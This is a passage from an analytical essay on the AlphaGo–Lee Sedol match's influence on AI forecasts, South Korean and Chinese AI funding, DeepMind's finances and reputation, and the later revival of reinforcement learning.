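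Christiano also wanted predictions. His own test for a slow takeoff was that world output should double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky was happy to bet against this, but the bet would be settled only when takeoff was under way or over, so Christiano asked for an earlier event on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky said that he expected human-level AI to be unlike other technologies, and did not offer a short-term prediction. This weakens his use of AlphaGo, because one jump in a neglected field does little to confirm a theory that does not predict where the next jump will come.

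Christiano's argument also has a gap, because competition smooths progress only in what companies are trying to improve. He had written himself that other features of a technology change rapidly all the time. A commenter on the debate suggested that the industry might be pursuing a shallow, marketable kind of intelligence, while a deeper kind is worth little until it is nearly complete. Few people would then be working on the deeper kind, and it could arrive as suddenly as AlphaGo did. The disagreement therefore depends on whether the abilities that matter most are ones companies already measure and pay for.

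### Whether researchers changed their forecasts

A survey run soon after the match suggests that AlphaGo had not convinced most AI researchers that human-level AI was near. Grace and colleagues ran it between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time, and the average of the fitted curves gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45.

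That was not an early forecast for its time. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer was 2057 to the question most like those in earlier surveys, which had given dates between 2035 and 2050. But the definition of human-level AI had become stricter. An earlier survey had asked only for a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which should come sooner than one that outperforms everyone at everything.

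The wording of the questions also made a big difference. The median answer was 40 years when respondents were asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI, but when they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. When respondents considered particular occupations first and then the automation of all of them, they put the even chance 90 years away. With differences this large, it would be hard to detect an AlphaGo effect of five or even ten years.

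The match's effect on forecasts would be hard to find in any case, because every respondent answered after it. Measuring it would have required asking the same people, or similar samples, the same question in both January and April 2016. The comparison with earlier surveys mixes AlphaGo with a new definition, a different group of researchers and several years of other progress in deep learning. The match could have brought forecasts forward while the stricter definition pushed them back by more. The later date therefore shows only that any shift due to AlphaGo was too small to outweigh everything else, and researchers may still have taken the match into account.

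Forty-two respondents gave a median estimate of 17.6 years until a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They evidently saw a large difference between beating Lee and learning as efficiently as Lee, which Yudkowsky did not address in his January argument. Most researchers had not adopted his view of takeoff either. Half thought it unlikely that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, was broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely.

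Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. This gap is more likely to have a lasting cause than to come from the match, even though Go is most popular in East Asia and the match was played in Seoul. Nobody had measured the gap before the match, and many of the Asian graduates were working elsewhere. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also found a similar gap in 2019, with graduates of Asian universities giving timelines 49% shorter than North American ones.

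Zhang and colleagues also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant. This comparison can't measure the effect of the Lee match, which came before both surveys, but AlphaGo Zero came between them, and forecasts did not become shorter. A new sample in 2019 gave 2060 for a somewhat easier definition, almost the same date as the 2016 respondents gave. The forecast for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new language models. Researchers reacted to technical progress, but mostly by changing their forecasts for directly related tasks.

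The big change in forecasts came later. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047 in a 2023 survey, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which doesn't prove that it caused the change, but nobody made a similar before-and-after comparison for AlphaGo.

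Forecasts made by other methods have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, central estimates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power fell in the 2030s, and that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expected it within one to four years. AGI usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. This is a less demanding standard than HLMI, which may explain part of the gap between these dates and 2047.

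## Whether the match moved money and raised DeepMind's standing

Any effect of the match on researchers' forecasts is hard to detect, but South Korea's government reacted within two days of the last game. On 17 March 2016, President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts at what HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* called a "hastily-arranged meeting". The same day, her government said it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million at the time) on AI by 2020.

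### South Korea's trillion won

Park called AlphaGo a wake-up call. *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) quotes her as crediting the "AlphaGo shock" with showing the country the importance of AI "before it is too late". Six large companies, including Samsung, LG and Hyundai Motor, agreed to join a new research centre. The trade ministry had already said on 14 March, with one game left to play, that it would raise annual research funding in areas such as robots and self-driving cars from 13 billion won to 20 billion won (ETNews, *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*).

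Most of the trillion won was not new money. The best estimate comes from *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of priorities for AI investment by Lee Dong-wook of KISTEP, a state institute that evaluates research spending. The government was already spending 135 billion won on AI in 2016, and Lee projected that existing programmes would cost 744 billion won from 2016 to 2020. The pledge therefore left room for about 260 billion won of extra spending.

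The existing budget also included little money for the methods that won in Seoul. In 2016 machine learning received 2.9 billion won, about 2% of the total, while brain science received 47.6 billion. The experts he surveyed ranked machine learning first among the core AI technologies, and he recommended it as one of the main uses for the extra money. By then ministries and companies were competing fiercely for funds, and some applicants reportedly relabelled existing projects as AI.

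His estimate covers only the March pledge. In August the government also chose AI as one of its national strategic projects, worth 768 billion won. It is unclear how much the two sums overlapped.

Some of the people the announcement was supposed to help were unenthusiastic about it. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AI economy*, the editorial writer Rah Hyun-cheol said that people in research and industry "don't seem particularly thrilled", because state support often brought meddling. He recalled that in the 1990s the government had pushed scientists to produce a Korean alternative to the operating system MS-DOS, with disastrous results. Five leading universities had also jointly protested against a funding system that rewarded the quantity of research. Rah gave only his impression of the mood, but Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the university KAIST, agreed with him, telling ETNews that open-source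 projects would do more for the field than large state-run programmes.

South Korea would probably have spent more on AI without the match. HeraldK's *Reality check* points out that the government had started Exobrain, a ten-year AI software project, in 2013. Critics also complained that the country's AI budget was less than a tenth of America's or Japan's, and ETNews reported that ministries responded by announcing one plan after another. But those comparisons were not new in March 2016, and they became urgent only after the match. AlphaGo can fairly be credited with the timing of the pledge and some of its size. The national AI strategy of 2019, which had a budget of 2.2 trillion won according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), is harder to credit to AlphaGo because many countries had such strategies by then.

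### China's "Sputnik moment"

The best-known claim about AlphaGo and money comes from Kai-Fu Lee, who wrote in an excerpt from *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik moment" for AI. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 had alarmed Americans and led to the creation of NASA. By Kai-Fu Lee's account, more than 280 million people in China watched the games against Lee Sedol, and AI fever broke out overnight. He conceded that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. He ran a venture capital fund in Beijing, so he was well placed to see the change, but he also had an interest in presenting it as historic.

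He meant the match against Lee Sedol and the one in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the best player in the world. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan, which DigiChina published in English as *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for the core AI industry to reach an annual output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times its estimated size in 2017, and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Officials are unlikely to have written a national plan in the two months after Ke lost, so if a Go match prompted it, the match against Lee is the better candidate.

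There is little direct testimony of the planners' thinking. Quartz (2017) relayed a newspaper report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in the plan. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, called the Lee match a turning point and wrote that two professors consulted on the plan had described it as a "Sputnik moment". He appears to rely on the same newspaper report, which would make the two accounts a single source.

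China's "Internet Plus" initiative, which Ding describes as closely tied to AI, dates from 2015. A plan for the robotics industry followed in April 2016 and a three-year AI plan in May, probably too soon after the match for officials to have started either in response to it. But these plans were narrower than the 2017 plan. In July 2016, four months after Lee lost, the government announced 15 large science and technology projects to run until 2030, and AI was not among them. In August, Tan Tieniu, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was still suggesting that China create an AI plan for the next decade or longer (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2016). The government added AI to the list in February 2017.

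The match may have influenced the government slowly, but this sequence does not fit an overnight change of course. The AI project that joined the list began as a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering for what it called "AI 2.0". Pan (2016) made the case for it in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*. He wrote that the match had attracted a new wave of global attention to AI, but he gave more weight to the spread of sensors and mobile devices, the growth of data and the demand for AI from industry and cities. He thought such outside conditions had always driven the field more than research had.

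Preparatory work on the State Council's plan may have begun before the match. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (Wu, Lu and Zhu, 2020), written by experts involved in the plan, dates it 2015–2030, though those dates are weak evidence compared with Tan's remark of August 2016. Most likely, Chinese scientists and officials were already pressing for more support for AI, and the match made it easier to win that support and justify the spending.

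### Investment was already rising

Private investors and technology companies had been putting money into AI for several years before the match. AlexNet's win in 2012 convinced many of them that neural networks worked. In 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a small company formed around Geoffrey Hinton, whose group had built AlexNet. Google bought DeepMind the next year for around £400 million, according to City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. Pan cites the research firm CB Insights, which counted about 140 AI firms acquired by large technology companies between 2011 and July 2016. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, before DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

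AI investment was also growing before the match in the two countries where AlphaGo made the greatest impression. McFaul and colleagues found that investment in South Korean AI companies had risen almost every year since 2014. In China, more AI companies were founded and more money was invested in them from 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years combined, according to figures that Ding cites. The match came more than two years into that period.

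Investment was already growing before the match, so a rise after March 2016 does not show that the match caused it. If investment doubled every two years and the match had no effect, the total for the three years after the match would still be 2.8 times the total for the three years before. To show an effect, one would need evidence that investment grew faster than it would have without the match, or that it grew faster in places where people cared about the match than elsewhere.

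Pan reports that AI investment in the first half of 2016 exceeded the total for all of 2015, which seems to pass the first test. But ten of those 26 weeks had passed before AlphaGo played Lee, and investors usually negotiate for weeks or months before they sign, so they must have agreed to many of the deals before the match. The Fan Hui result in January could have influenced a few more.

There is also some evidence for the second test. According to Kai-Fu Lee, Chinese startups received 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, surpassing American startups for the first time. A shift towards the country with the largest audience for the match is better evidence that the match moved money than a rise in the world total. Kai-Fu Lee presents the funding as a response to the State Council's plan, but the plan came out more than halfway through 2017, so investors could have invested some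 of it before then. The shift could also reflect the large Chinese market and support from local governments, such as Tianjin's, which announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan.

Governments outside East Asia were also turning to AI. A timeline by SPRi, a South Korean institute for software policy, lists a Japanese council on AI strategy from April 2016, the Chinese three-year plan from May and two White House reports from October. Few Americans had followed the match, so at least the American reports probably had another cause, most obviously general progress in deep learning. The investment boom since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is far larger than anything in these years, and it depends on language models that people and companies pay to use.

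### What Google spent on DeepMind

DeepMind has to file accounts in Britain, which makes its finances easier to follow than those of most research groups inside large companies. In 2016 its staff and related costs rose from £44.2 million to £104.7 million, as Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reported. Its income was £40.2 million, all of it for work done for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, Thomson (2020), in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* give much larger figures for the next three years:

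| Year | Income | Staff and related costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54.4 million | about £200 million | £302.2 million |
| 2018 | £102.8 million | £398 million | £470.2 million |
| 2019 | £265.5 million | £468 million | £476.6 million |

By 2018 DeepMind was losing more in a year than Google had paid for the company. In 2019 Google waived a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind.

DeepMind's staff costs more than doubled in 2016, but they roughly doubled again in each of the next two years. The year of the match does not stand out, so the increase is weak evidence that Google was rewarding DeepMind for it. Pay was also rising throughout the industry. The Standard reported that leading researchers could earn more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted to hire them. The accounts are what one would expect if Google had decided in 2014 to build a large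 laboratory and then did so. A failure in Seoul might have made Google less patient, but the figures cannot show that.

DeepMind's losses are also a poor measure of what it was worth to Google. When a company sells mainly to its parent, its profit depends on the prices the two agree. In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £43.8 million, after its income had more than tripled to £826.2 million. It gave no specific reason for the increase, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentioned a suspicion of creative accounting.

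### From AlphaGo to the Nobel Prize

The match helped DeepMind's reputation more than it visibly helped the company's finances. The journal *Science* named it a runner-up for breakthrough of the year, and the Chinese Weiqi Association gave AlphaGo the rank of 9-dan professional. For the tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) claimed in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo began the modern era of AI and that he knew, the moment it won in Seoul, that the technology was ready for scientific problems.

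His main example is AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 solved the long-standing problem of predicting a protein's 3D structure. DeepMind then published predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, and more than 3 million researchers now use the database. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. The article also quotes Lee Sedol, now an adjunct professor at the South Korean university UNIST, who called the match a "roadmap from the future".

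This is the company's own account, and it simplifies the technical history. AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that biologists had already determined by experiment. It did not play against itself or search through moves, and it shares little with AlphaGo beyond deep neural networks. Hassabis himself calls AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements and helped DeepMind reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaGo's most direct descendant. AlphaGo more plausibly helped AlphaFold by leaving DeepMind with money, good staff and a parent company willing to wait four years for a result.

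### The return of reinforcement learning

AlphaGo also made reinforcement learning famous. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about the method and its use in games, begins with the last day of the match and states that one of its main purposes is to explain AlphaGo's technology. DeepMind went on to build AlphaZero and then AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II. But few commercial tasks suited the method as well as games did.

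Around 2020 attention moved to language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next word in human writing. Developers still used reinforcement learning, in a smaller role, to reward the answers that people preferred. It became central again in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This kind of training works best on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. Reasoning models are more like the AlphaGo that beat Lee than like AlphaGo Zero, because they first learn from people and then improve through rewards.

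Hassabis says the latest versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model, use some of the techniques pioneered with AlphaGo and AlphaZero. His claim is credible, though reinforcement learning is decades older than AlphaGo and couldn't do much for language models until they became good at reasoning in words.

Investors have recently put money into the older idea of reinforcement learning. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, Fortune (2026) reported in January. The company aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning instead of language models. In April it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest first funding round ever. Allowing for inflation, that is about as much as South Korea pledged to the whole field of AI in 2016. The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence* put the valuation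 at $5.1 billion, for a company with no product or revenue. The British government's fund Sovereign AI (2026) also invested, describing Silver as "one of the defining figures in modern AI".

This investment in Ineffable is probably the largest private one that anyone can trace to AlphaGo, although Silver also led AlphaZero and AlphaStar and worked on Gemini. Little of it helps DeepMind. Ineffable has been hiring researchers from DeepMind, and Fortune (2026) wrote in September that departures to rival companies had added to a perception that DeepMind was struggling.
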